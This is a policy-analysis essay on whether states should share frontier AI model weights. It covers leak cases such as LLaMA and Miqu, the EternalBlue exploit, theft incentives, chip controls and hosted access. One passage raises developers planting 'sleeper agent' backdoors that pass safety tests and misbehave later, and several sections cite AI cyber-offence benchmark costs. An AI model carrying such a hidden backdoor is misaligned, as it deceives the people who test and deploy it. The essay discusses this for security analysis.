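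R = Σ αᵢ + max(0, maxᵢ(πᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ))

where αᵢ, with a single subscript, is the harm that state i would suffer from the sale it fears most.

Suppose that a buyer would pay 40 for the weapon, and that two of the buyer's neighbours, who don't want the weapon themselves, would lose 30 and 25 if it were sold. The seller can earn 40 by selling, or up to 55 by having both neighbours pay it not to sell. Neither neighbour can rely on the other to pay, because the seller would rather take the buyer's 40 than a single neighbour's payment. The seller should keep the weapon whenever the total harm from a sale exceeds what any buyer would gain.

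The result mostly holds when buyers keep their valuations secret. In one of the paper's examples, with two buyers, the value of the weapon and the harm from a sale are random amounts between 0 and 1. The best minimum price is 3/4, compared with 1/2 if a sale harmed nobody. The seller sells less often and makes up for it by collecting payments from buyers who don't get the weapon.

An offer of this kind makes sharing less attractive, because the state loses the offer if it shares. The missile shipment above was worth 18 to the giver, so a rival could stop it by offering 20. Jehiel and colleagues describe a similar deal in which China agreed not to sell its M-9 and M-11 missiles to Arab countries and the United States agreed to lift an embargo on satellite exports to China.

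Half of this result applies well to model weights. If a file might leak to everyone, giving it to any one recipient threatens many states, and their combined harm can easily exceed the recipient's gain. The giver also loses little by carrying out a threat to share, because it keeps its own copy.

A state's promise not to share a model is much harder to believe than a promise not to share missiles. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit itself, and Ukraine could do so by dismantling its missiles in front of witnesses. A state that takes money to withhold a model still has the model, and could later share it in secret or ask for more money. It could offer to delete the model, but nobody could be sure that it had deleted every copy. Yearly payments that stop if a copy turns up would help, if the payers could trace the copy to the state that shared it. They would also have to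 pay every other state able to share an equivalent model.

### Selling what the buyer can resell

A state that shares model weights usually wants something in return, such as a military base, diplomatic support or access to intelligence. It may have trouble getting this from more than one recipient. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) studies a seller whose buyers can copy the information and resell it. In its model, pairs of buyers and sellers meet at random and bargain over a price. Once two parties hold the information, the price approaches zero as meetings become more frequent.

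The price of the second copy falls because each seller fears losing the sale to the other, while the buyer loses very little by waiting. Buyers expect this, so they don't want to pay for the first copy. Suppose there are two buyers who each value the information at 1, and that buyer and seller split the gains equally. If resale were impossible, the seller would get 1/2 from each buyer. If resale is possible and everybody expects every meeting to end in a sale, the seller gets nothing, because each buyer would rather wait and buy second.

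The seller can earn somewhat more by refusing to sell to one buyer until the other has paid. The buyer chosen to go first can't wait for the other to buy, so it pays 1/2. The other then gets the information for almost nothing. Ali and colleagues prove that the seller can't earn more than this by selling information alone. It gets a normal price from at most one buyer, however many there are.

A seller can avoid losing revenue to resale by collecting payment before releasing anything. It issues tokens with no value of their own, one fewer than the number of buyers, and announces that whoever is left without a token must buy the first copy at full price. Buyers will pay for a token because its holder can wait and get the information almost free. With two buyers who each value the information at 1, the seller gets about 1/2 for the token and 1/2 for the information, as much as if resale were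 impossible. With ten buyers who value it at 100 each, the seller would get about 500, compared with 50 if it could sell only the information.

Something similar could happen to a state that shares weights. Suppose that only 20 of the 50 it gains from each ally comes from the ally's greater strength, and the other 30 comes from favours in return. If the later allies could get the file from the first one, they would have no reason to do the giver any favours. The giver's total from five recipients would fall from +48.3 to about −72, because it would lose 30 from each of the last four. It would do better to have all five sign agreements before it delivers any copies, because it can't rely on collecting the favours afterwards, as a supplier of fighter jets can by controlling the spare parts.

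States probably wouldn't resell weights as freely as the paper's buyers do. Those buyers are identical, and none of them loses anything when another gets the information. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite earlier work in which such losses deter buyers from reselling. An ally that values its advantage over its neighbours has a good reason to keep the weights to itself. It may also want the giver's next model, which the giver can refuse to send if the last one turned up elsewhere. Prepayment is also limited, because it works only on buyers who are there at the start. A state that becomes interested two years later can go to any existing holder.

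A state has the most bargaining power over its model weights before it first shares them. Afterwards, other states have less reason to pay it for a copy, because the first recipient can supply one too. They also have less reason to pay the original state to withhold the weights, because they would have to pay the first recipient to withhold its copy as well.

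## How copies spread after a first transfer or theft

Once a giver has shared model weights, whether they spread further depends on the recipient's employees, security and future interests. Early on, two AI companies each gave a file of weights to people they had chosen, and strangers were soon downloading it.

### LLaMA and the approved researchers

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with about 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories had to apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case. On 3 March, a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

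The link led to a torrent, a file that people share over the BitTorrent network, which needs no central server to store it. Each person who downloads the file also sends pieces of it to others, so popular files have more sources. At two bytes per parameter, the four LLaMA models together take up about 235 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection could download in a little over five hours.

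On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove some copies of the weights, and Hugging Face did. Two weeks later, in its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), Meta asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a small program that downloaded the weights. GitHub applied the request to 403 code collections, because other users had copied the original hundreds of times. But neither site controlled the private computers that were sharing the torrent.

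The leak is weak evidence about how trustworthy any one researcher was. Suppose Meta had approved 500 people, each with an independent 1% chance of leaking the file. The chance of at least one leak would be 99.3%. To bring that down to 20%, each person's chance would have to be about 1 in 2,240. In a letter to Meta, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them (Hawley, 2023).

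The senators thought Meta should have expected the leak, and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta may not have minded much, since in July 2023 it published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. A state sharing a secret model with five allies would presumably choose its recipients more carefully than Meta did, so the LLaMA leak is a poor guide to the p of a close ally.

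### The Mistral customer's employee

The next leak came from a much smaller group. In late January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Users found that it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one test and suspected that it belonged to Mistral, a French AI company. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked version was quantised (its weights were rounded to take up less memory) and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps an owner recognise a copy.

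LLaMA probably leaked because it had so many recipients, but Mistral had supplied only a few selected customers, so the number of recipients can't explain this leak. A customer's p depends on everyone there who can reach the file. If 50 employees have access and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the customer's p is about 5%. A defence ministry might well give access to more people than that. Wellerstein's objection to treating a state as one decision-maker also applies to estimating p from an ally's intentions alone, because an entirely loyal government may still employ someone who would leak the file to show off.

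Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had already published. It gave the model to the customer, whose employee leaked it. The leaked weights had been rounded, and within days another user had converted them back to a format with more bits per weight. That doesn't restore the lost precision, but it makes further training easier.

Few comparable cases have come to light since. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that a misconfigured website system at the AI company Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents in March 2026, including draft announcements of an unreleased model, but it doesn't mention any weights. Later cases may be rare less because security has improved than because companies have changed how they share models. The leading developers now mostly publish a model's weights or keep them on machines they control,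 so they less often give outsiders weights that are meant to stay secret, as Meta did in 2023.

These cases don't give a rate for p either, because a leak on a public message board makes the news, while a delivery that goes well or a copy quietly given to one friend doesn't. OpenAI's o3 went to Los Alamos in 2025 and there is no public sign that it has gone anywhere else, but one careful recipient is too few to estimate p from, as are two careless ones.

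### Tracing a leak and recalling a file

A giver can use a watermark to find out whose copy leaked. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests training a model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase. If a suspicious model turns up online, the developer can enter the phrase and check for the reaction. Using a different phrase for each recipient lets the giver identify whose copy it is. But further training may weaken the reaction, and the watermark doesn't show whether the recipient sold the copy or had it stolen.

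Being able to trace a leak helps the giver by making recipients more careful beforehand. In the previous section's example, a 20% chance of losing 300 brought the total for one ally to −10. If the fear of getting caught halves the chance of a leak, the total rises to +20 and the giver should share. But if a leak happens anyway, the giver still loses the full 300, even if it knows who leaked the weights.

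Meta may have been able to identify its leaker too. According to a single report, in Analytics India Magazine, the LLaMA files still contained a unique code meant for tracing leaks. The torrent remained available anyway. Mensch knew that a customer's employee had leaked the Mistral model, and he appears to have responded with a comment on Hugging Face that the poster "might consider attribution". The files were still on Hugging Face when VentureBeat published its article. Mensch could joke about the leak because the model was old and he had better ones coming, but a government would take the leak of its best military model more seriously.

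To recall a file, its owner would have to find every copy, get every holder to delete it, and check that they had. A copy can sit on an ordinary drive under any name, so satellites can't spot it as they might a centrifuge plant. The Swiss government couldn't account for every copy of the Tinner bomb designs even in its own archives. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) concludes that weights cannot be "unreleased", and that a government might have to coordinate with everyone who holds them. The paper recommends that governments put most of their effort into preventing theft.

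Copies also don't get worse as they spread. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises openly published models as torrents with checksums. A checksum is a short number that software calculates from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file almost always changes the number. Someone who downloads a copy of a copy can therefore confirm that it matches the original. Pirate Face exaggerates when it promises that its links "can never be taken down", because a torrent stops working when nobody keeps the file online. But an owner can't count on this happening to a model that people still want.

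### EternalBlue

One government's digital weapon, EternalBlue, has already spread in this way. It was an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. It attacked the file-sharing part of Microsoft Windows and could take over a computer without its user clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, had used it for more than five years.

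Somebody obtained a copy of the exploit. Microsoft released a software update that fixed the flaw on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Nobody has publicly established who they were.

Four weeks later, WannaCry, a ransomware program that locked victims' files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals and clinics had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June another program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue and other methods to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Both governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

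Two of America's adversaries used an American tool within eleven weeks of its publication, and neither needed to steal it. The giver's p covers only the first escape. After that, the file's spread depends on who wants it. Much of the damage fell outside the United States, and the sum in the previous section leaves that damage out because H counts only the giver's own losses. A government that uses that sum will therefore be willing to take more risk than its neighbours would like.

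Unlike a copied model, EternalBlue depended on a flaw in Windows, so Microsoft could make it useless against any computer that installed the update. The update came out two months before WannaCry, which mostly hit machines whose owners hadn't installed it. NotPetya spread more successfully to updated machines, but only because it could also use stolen passwords.

The original developer cannot disable a copied model with a patch, because the copy runs on the holder's machines, where the developer cannot change the weights. Defenders can still fix the flaws that the model finds in their software, perhaps by using the same model to look for them first. But these fixes only protect against particular attacks, and the holder can use the model to look for more flaws or for something else.

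Another group seems to have had closely related NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a hacking group American officials have linked to China, was using versions of them in March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after seeing an American attack. Buckeye used the tools against a handful of targets for about a year and, as far as anyone knows, told nobody. It had good reason to keep quiet, because Microsoft would have fixed the flaws once they were public, and Buckeye would have lost its advantage.

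### Whether a state has stolen a frontier model

As of early October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). American accusations against China have mostly concerned distillation, which doesn't require the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale.

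AESOP Academy (2026), a little-known website, makes a stronger claim. It reported in April that American officials had accused the Chinese government of stealing AI models and had described weights turning up on private Chinese servers. It didn't identify a company that had lost a model, so the accusation is well short of confirmed.

The absence of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because the victim may not notice a theft, and a company that does notice may prefer not to tell its customers. Thieves have also taken material closely related to the weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that in 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its AI designs. In 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

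### What a thief state gains by sharing

A state that steals a model has less exclusivity to lose by sharing it, because the victim still has a copy. The thief also avoids the cost of training, but this saving shouldn't make it more willing to share, because a developer that paid for training can't recover the money by withholding the model.

A state's incentive to keep a stolen model to itself depends on whether the victim has released it. If the victim already sells access, the thief has only a small advantage over other countries. But only the thief and the victim have an unreleased model. Banerjee thinks a thief gains the most in this case, particularly if the model speeds up AI research and helps a country that is behind to catch up. The Cipher Brief article makes a similar argument about China. A state that has stolen such a model has a strong reason to keep it, much as Buckeye kept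 its tools.

The thief also faces a cost that the rightful owner doesn't. If it passes the file on, someone may find out about the theft. With q for the chance that sharing exposes it and X for the cost to the thief, the thief gains by sharing if

A − E − pH − qX > 0

A thief risks retaliation, such as sanctions or a cyberattack. It also risks losing access, because the victim will look for the weakness it used and close it. Banerjee says a thief might get only one chance before the companies tighten their security, though he wouldn't be surprised if it got many.

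A thief that can keep its theft secret may be more willing to share a model than the owner was. If the thief's main rival is the victim, that rival already has the model. In the earlier example, this raised the total for sharing with one ally from −10 to +30. If exposure would subtract 150 from that total, the thief should share as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. The owner's rival didn't have the model, so the owner should have withheld it from the same ally.

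Publicly accusing the thief therefore also weakens its incentive to keep the file to itself. Once the theft is public, the thief has less to fear from revealing it again by passing the file on. The victim would have to threaten a separate punishment for doing so.

### An ally, a customer and an armed group

A state that shares stolen weights with an ally mainly has to consider whether the ally will remain one. The ally would share the blame if this became public, so it has its own reason to keep quiet, but it will still have the weights if the alliance ends. The ally may also be wary of accepting them. The Cipher Brief article mentions experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests and misbehaved later. A developer that expected theft could plant something similar, and neither the thief nor its ally could easily rule that out.

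Exposure is the main concern for a thief selling stolen weights, because the payment is unlikely to justify the risk. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay $100 million or more for them, but doubts that they are worth much if free models are only a couple of months behind. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, counts at least seven Chinese developers with capable models that anyone can download. A buyer would want proof that the stolen model was better than these, so the thief would have to demonstrate it, and every buyer who declined would know about the theft. A buyer who did pay could resell the file, as in the model by Ali and colleagues.

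A government able to steal from a leading AI company probably doesn't need $100 million badly enough to take these risks, but an officer with access to the file might. As with Khan's network, an insider is the more likely seller, whatever the government's policy.

Sharing the model with an armed proxy, a group that fights on a state's behalf, carries the greatest risk of retaliation. The group would use the model to attack someone, and the victims would investigate. If they seized one of the group's computers and found the file, the developer could use a secret phrase to test whether the model was its own. The state might then have to answer for both the theft and the attack. The group would probably also guard the file poorly, and it might lack the chips to run the model. The state can avoid most of these problems by running the model itself and passing on the results. No state is known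 to have given an armed group a nuclear weapon, though states have supplied such groups with many rockets.

A thief could also publish the weights anonymously. Banerjee considers this unlikely for a state because of the diplomatic damage if the theft became known. But the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools, and nobody has proved who they were. A secret phrase would show whose model it was, but not who had stolen it. Publication would make most sense for a weak state that could make little use of the model and mainly wanted to end the victim's lead, though the state's own enemies would get the model too.

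### The Soviet Union's promise to China

The closest historical case is the Soviet Union, which stole American bomb designs and later agreed to help an ally build a bomb. Its most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The United States had lost its monopoly, but it still had its bombs and designs.

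On 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union secretly promised China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. It had already helped China build a research reactor and look for uranium. It later helped with an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, and it supplied an early ballistic missile. In the summer of 1958, three Soviet weapon designers lectured on the bomb in Beijing.

The sample never arrived, although Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, recalled in his memoirs that his specialists had assembled it and packed it for shipment. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership told China that it would not send the bomb or the data, because doing so might upset talks with the United States and Britain about a ban on nuclear tests. It withdrew its advisers in the summer of 1960.

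The talks were probably only part of the reason. At a 1957 meeting in Moscow, Mao Zedong had spoken calmly of a nuclear war that might kill half of humanity. In August 1958, China began shelling islands held by Taiwan, risking a war with the United States that could have drawn in China's treaty ally, the Soviet Union. The two governments had also quarrelled over Soviet proposals for a joint submarine fleet and a naval radio station in China. Khrushchev had good reason to doubt that China would follow Moscow's lead, or even stay friendly, once it had a bomb. In the sum, A had fallen and E had risen.

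This fits the idea that a thief's main worry about an ally is how long the alliance will last. But the case doesn't test the fear of exposure, because Fuchs had confessed in 1950 and the theft was common knowledge. By 1957 the Soviet Union also had its own designs, including hydrogen bombs, and an early atomic bomb was no longer its best weapon. A state that had only recently stolen a model would be in a very different position.

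Khrushchev could change his mind because the help came in stages. When he stopped it, China had some equipment and its notes from the lectures, but no sample bomb and no full set of data. According to Chinese accounts, the scientists found that one figure in the notes did not match their own results, and they repeated the calculation nine times before concluding that the Soviet figure was wrong. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, more than five years after the Soviet letter. The withdrawal probably delayed the bomb, though nobody can say by how much. By 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, and China had nuclear weapons that Soviet help had helped it build sooner.

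If Khrushchev had been able to send a complete model file in October 1957, his change of mind twenty months later would have come too late. China would have had an exact copy from the first day, with no wrong figures to puzzle over. He could still have withheld later versions, and perhaps engineers and chips, much as he did with the advisers. A state that doubts an ally's future loyalty can partly restore the old staged transfer by sending an older model first and waiting to see whether it turns up elsewhere. But a recipient that wants the newer model has good reason not to pass on the older one until the newer one arrives.

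## Why chips and time limit what a copy is worth

A state that has shared a model's weights can still withhold the chips needed to run the model. It may also have given up less than it seems, because other developers will probably match the model within months.

### What one running copy needs

A model answers quickly only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a model of 2 trillion parameters at one byte each needs 15 of them. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so the model would run on two servers. That leaves 256 gigabytes for the intermediate results that the software keeps for each conversation in progress.

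Two trillion parameters is a reasonable guess. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. At one byte each, Kimi K3's weights would fill 20 H200s. A holder who is short of chips can round each weight to half a byte, which would fit the 2-trillion-parameter model into a single server but usually lowers its quality somewhat.

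Rental prices vary between suppliers and change quickly, but at a round $3 an hour per chip, the two servers cost $48 an hour, or $1,152 a day, which a well-funded criminal group could pay. One running copy can do many jobs at once, because the software computes the next word of many conversations in a single pass through the weights. Suppose it can run 50 agents, each working through a task by itself with about 5 gigabytes of working memory.

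| Use | Agents at once | Running copies | Chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small group | 50 | 1 | 16 | $1,152 |
| A large cyber operation | 50,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 | $1.15 million |
| A national economy | 10 million | 200,000 | 3.2 million | $230 million |

The numbers of agents are invented, but demand for running models is already very large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) a day, or about 460 million a second. A gang and a government can get very different amounts of work from the same weights file.

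### Chips in place of spare parts

An ally without enough chips may need some of the giver's. What the giver loses by sharing, c in the earlier calculations, is therefore close to zero only if the recipient can find its own chips.

A state that controls the supply of chips can regain some of the influence that a supplier of fighter jets has through spare parts. It can count the chips, require a licence for each shipment and refuse the next one. It can also restrict chips to a country that stole the weights or got them from somebody else.

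The United States has already used this kind of pressure on China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US Department of Commerce tightened rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, then reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Meanwhile, data centres elsewhere in Asia had spare capacity.

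Cutting off chips works more slowly than cutting off spare parts. Iran needed new parts to keep its F-14s flying, but a recipient that owns its chips can run a model on them for years after the last delivery. The cutoff mostly stops it from expanding. Sixteen chips are also easy to hide among the thousands that a country's universities and companies use for ordinary work. But if the chips are rented, their owner can end the recipient's access the same day.

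Few states can control a recipient's access to chips. France could share a French model, but it couldn't stop the recipient from buying American or Chinese chips. Even the United States may not keep this control for long. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek is adapting its software to chips made by Huawei. Rostoum thinks that Huawei can still make only a fraction of what American suppliers can, and that computing power will decide the competition now that the two countries' models are nearly equal. But she expects restrictions on chip sales to gain the United States only a few years.

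Chip controls can still change the sharing decision. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of a leak that would lose the giver 300 brought the total for sharing with one ally to −10. Suppose 200 of that 300 comes from uses that need large numbers of chips, and chip controls prevent three quarters of those uses. The loss from a leak then falls to 150, and the total rises to +20. If the giver also has to supply the ally with chips worth 10, the total is +10.

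### When running the model is the main cost

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that stolen and published weights matter somewhat less if models become expensive to run. Developers used to improve their models mainly by spending more on training. Since OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, they have also improved them by using more computing to answer each question, known as inference compute. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute can help as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute, although the gains often level off.

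He then imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-5 and further progress comes from using 100 times as much compute on each task. The same chips could then handle only 1% as many tasks as they could with an equally capable model that didn't need the extra compute. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and a thief wants to use it for a billion tasks. If each task costs 10 cents, running the model costs $100 million, and stealing the weights saves the thief about 91% of the combined cost of training and running it. If each task costs $10, running the model costs $10 billion, and stealing the weights saves only about 9%.

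The thief saves the same $1 billion either way. If it didn't know how to train such a model, the theft also gives it something it couldn't have made at any price. So Ord's argument applies best to a thief that is short of chips and wants to use the model at scale. The essay *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* adds that even if one state steals another's model, the state with more chips and electricity for inference may outcompete the other. That should reassure a superpower more than a small country with one good AI company.

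Some evidence suggests that extra computing makes the same weights more capable. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. With a budget of 2 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could solve about half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With 10 million tokens, it could solve about half of those that take an expert 10.5 hours.

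The effect on the value of weights depends, though, on where developers use the extra inference. They can have one model work at length on hard problems and then train its successor on the results. The improvement then ends up in the successor's weights, so anyone who obtains the file gets it without paying for the earlier runs. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to train o3 in this way. He considers the effects of this kind of scaling more ambiguous than those of extra inference at deployment. He has also become a little more cautious about the effects of inference at deployment. An earlier version of his report, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), said that it would lower the importance of weights, without the qualifier "somewhat".

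### Harm that needs only a few copies

Ord makes an exception for someone who needs a model to do only a few things very well, such as finding the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon. Such a person can use a lot of computing on each question. If extra computing makes weaker models good enough for the job, more models become dangerous.

Hacking can also be cheap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two, and AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. But at $46 a run, an attacker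 could try 1,000 networks for $46,000. The larger budget in the Lyptus tests, 10 million tokens, would cost less than $10 at the Opus price.

In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, found that an open model could turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, which gives an attacker time to work out what flaw it repairs. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The victim would have to click only once. At that price, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent such attacks.

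Running costs are also falling. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the size of the drop varied between tasks. In August 2025, it found that one gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

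Someone who holds a stolen 2-terabyte file won't get all of these savings, because the file doesn't shrink when other developers make smaller models. They still benefit from cheaper chips and better software, and can use the stolen model to train a smaller one. Ord's argument therefore gives a state some reason to worry less about a rival running its model across an entire economy, but very little reason to worry less about criminals.

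### How far behind the open models are

The state that shares a model also loses its exclusivity when someone else publishes an equally good one. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into its Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at three months.

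The 8-point gap suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months. The two estimates can differ partly because scores rise in jumps. If a closed developer releases a much better model tomorrow, the gap in points grows at once, although the open models still match the best closed model of four months ago. A giver therefore shouldn't assume that four months is how long its newest model will stay ahead.

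*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score to the open model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score on 1 September. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Other leading open models were 71 to 175 days behind at release.

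Open models seem to lag further behind on hacking. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

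These figures may understate the best closed models' lead on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

### Sharing a three-month-old model

If a model's exclusivity lasts L months, sharing the model at age a months gives up at most L − a months of exclusivity. If L is four, a state that shares a three-month-old model gives up at most one month, and a state that shares it after four months gives up none.

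How much exclusivity a state gives up by sharing a model depends heavily on how long open models take to catch up. If they take 64 days, a three-month-old model has no exclusivity left, but if they take 175 days, it has nearly three months left. For a model whose main value is in hacking, six or seven months is a better estimate of the lag than four, so sharing it at three months old would give up three or four months of exclusivity. The public figures also exclude the time each developer had its model before releasing it.

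A secret model might keep its lead for longer than any of these figures suggest. Competitors may be catching up partly through distillation, which requires access to the model. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models, now three to six months behind, could fall about nine months behind if American companies prevented it. How much distillation helps is disputed. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on it, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for the progress of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) is that the company is very good at its work.

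The ally's gain can also fade. An ally that can download an equally good model next month has little reason to thank the giver for one today. In the example with one ally, suppose three quarters of both the gain of 50 and the possible loss of 300 are gone after three months. The total is then 12.5 − 0.2 × 75, or −2.5. The giver should still withhold the model, but much less depends on the decision.

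Waiting helps only if the giver's possible losses shrink faster than the ally's gain. This could happen if the only open models that catch up are Chinese and the ally's government refuses to use them for official work. The ally would then still gain 50 from the giver's old model, and the total would rise to +35. This may be fairly common among American allies, since defence ministries care where their software comes from.

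Losses from misuse may not shrink as fast as the lead does. An open model with the same average score as a closed one may still be worse at the task an attacker cares about, as Kimi K3 was. Leaking the closed model would then add a danger that the open model doesn't pose. AISI also describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. Software companies and hospitals may need longer than four months to do this, and a leak would give them less time.

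Suppose that 200 of the possible loss comes from losing the lead and 100 from misuse, and that only the first of these shrinks over time. After three months, the giver would lose 50 + 100 = 150 from a leak. With a 20% chance of a leak, the expected loss is 30. If the ally still gains 50, the total is +20. If the ally's gain has also fallen to 12.5, the total is −17.5, which is worse than when the model was new. So besides the model's age, a government has to consider what the ally could use instead and what an attacker could do with this model but not with the ones already available.

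### How slowly weapons age

Missiles and centrifuges lose their value much more slowly than model weights. The Javelin missile entered American service in 1996, and Ukrainian soldiers were using it against Russian tanks in 2022. In 2025 Iran was still enriching uranium with centrifuges based on a design Khan stole in the 1970s. These centrifuges separate uranium just as well when other countries have better ones. Waiting three months to send such equipment barely changes what a state gives or risks.

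A three-month wait could use up most of an AI model's lead over its competitors, but an ally can keep using an old model for as long as it has suitable chips. A state that shares a model quickly loses the advantage of being the only one with such a model, though it would soon have lost that anyway. If it later falls out with the ally, it will probably have a better model by then, whereas a state that regrets supplying centrifuges may have to deal with the consequences for decades.

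A leaked model can be misused for as long as a centrifuge can. If it can help someone make a biological weapon today, it will still be able to in ten years, when far more people will probably be able to afford the chips to run it. The leak will stop mattering only if models with the same ability are freely available anyway or governments have found a defence against the weapon.

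## Sharing the use of a model without handing over its weights

A state can let an ally use a model while keeping the weights on machines the state controls, so it never has to get them back. There are several ways to do this, and each leaves the state with more control than handing over the weights would, but gives the ally a less useful or less dependable model.

### Hosted access

With hosted access, as at Argonne, the ally sends questions over a network and receives only the answers. Only the host's staff can reach the weights file or cut off the ally's access.

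In the running example, giving one ally the file had an expected value of −10, because the expected loss from a 20% chance of a leak outweighed the gain of 50. Suppose hosted access brings the giver a gain of only 40, since the ally can't freely retrain the hosted model and won't trust it with everything, but adds just 2% to the chance of a leak, because the weights aren't copied to a new place.

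40 − 0.02 × 300 = 34

The giver should therefore offer access to the model even when it should withhold the weights. At a 2% chance of a leak, any gain above 6 justifies offering access. The host has to supply the chips, and if they are worth 10 to it elsewhere, the total falls to 24.

Letting an ally query a model that stays on the host's servers is by far the most mature arrangement, since hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT this way. The ally has to trust the host with its questions. According to *Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, a developer that runs its own service sees what users ask, who they are, where they connect from and how they behave over time. If a customer uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon sees the requests and Anthropic may see little or nothing, because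 Amazon promises not to pass them on. An ally can therefore choose which company to trust, although in this case both are American.

### A sealed installation

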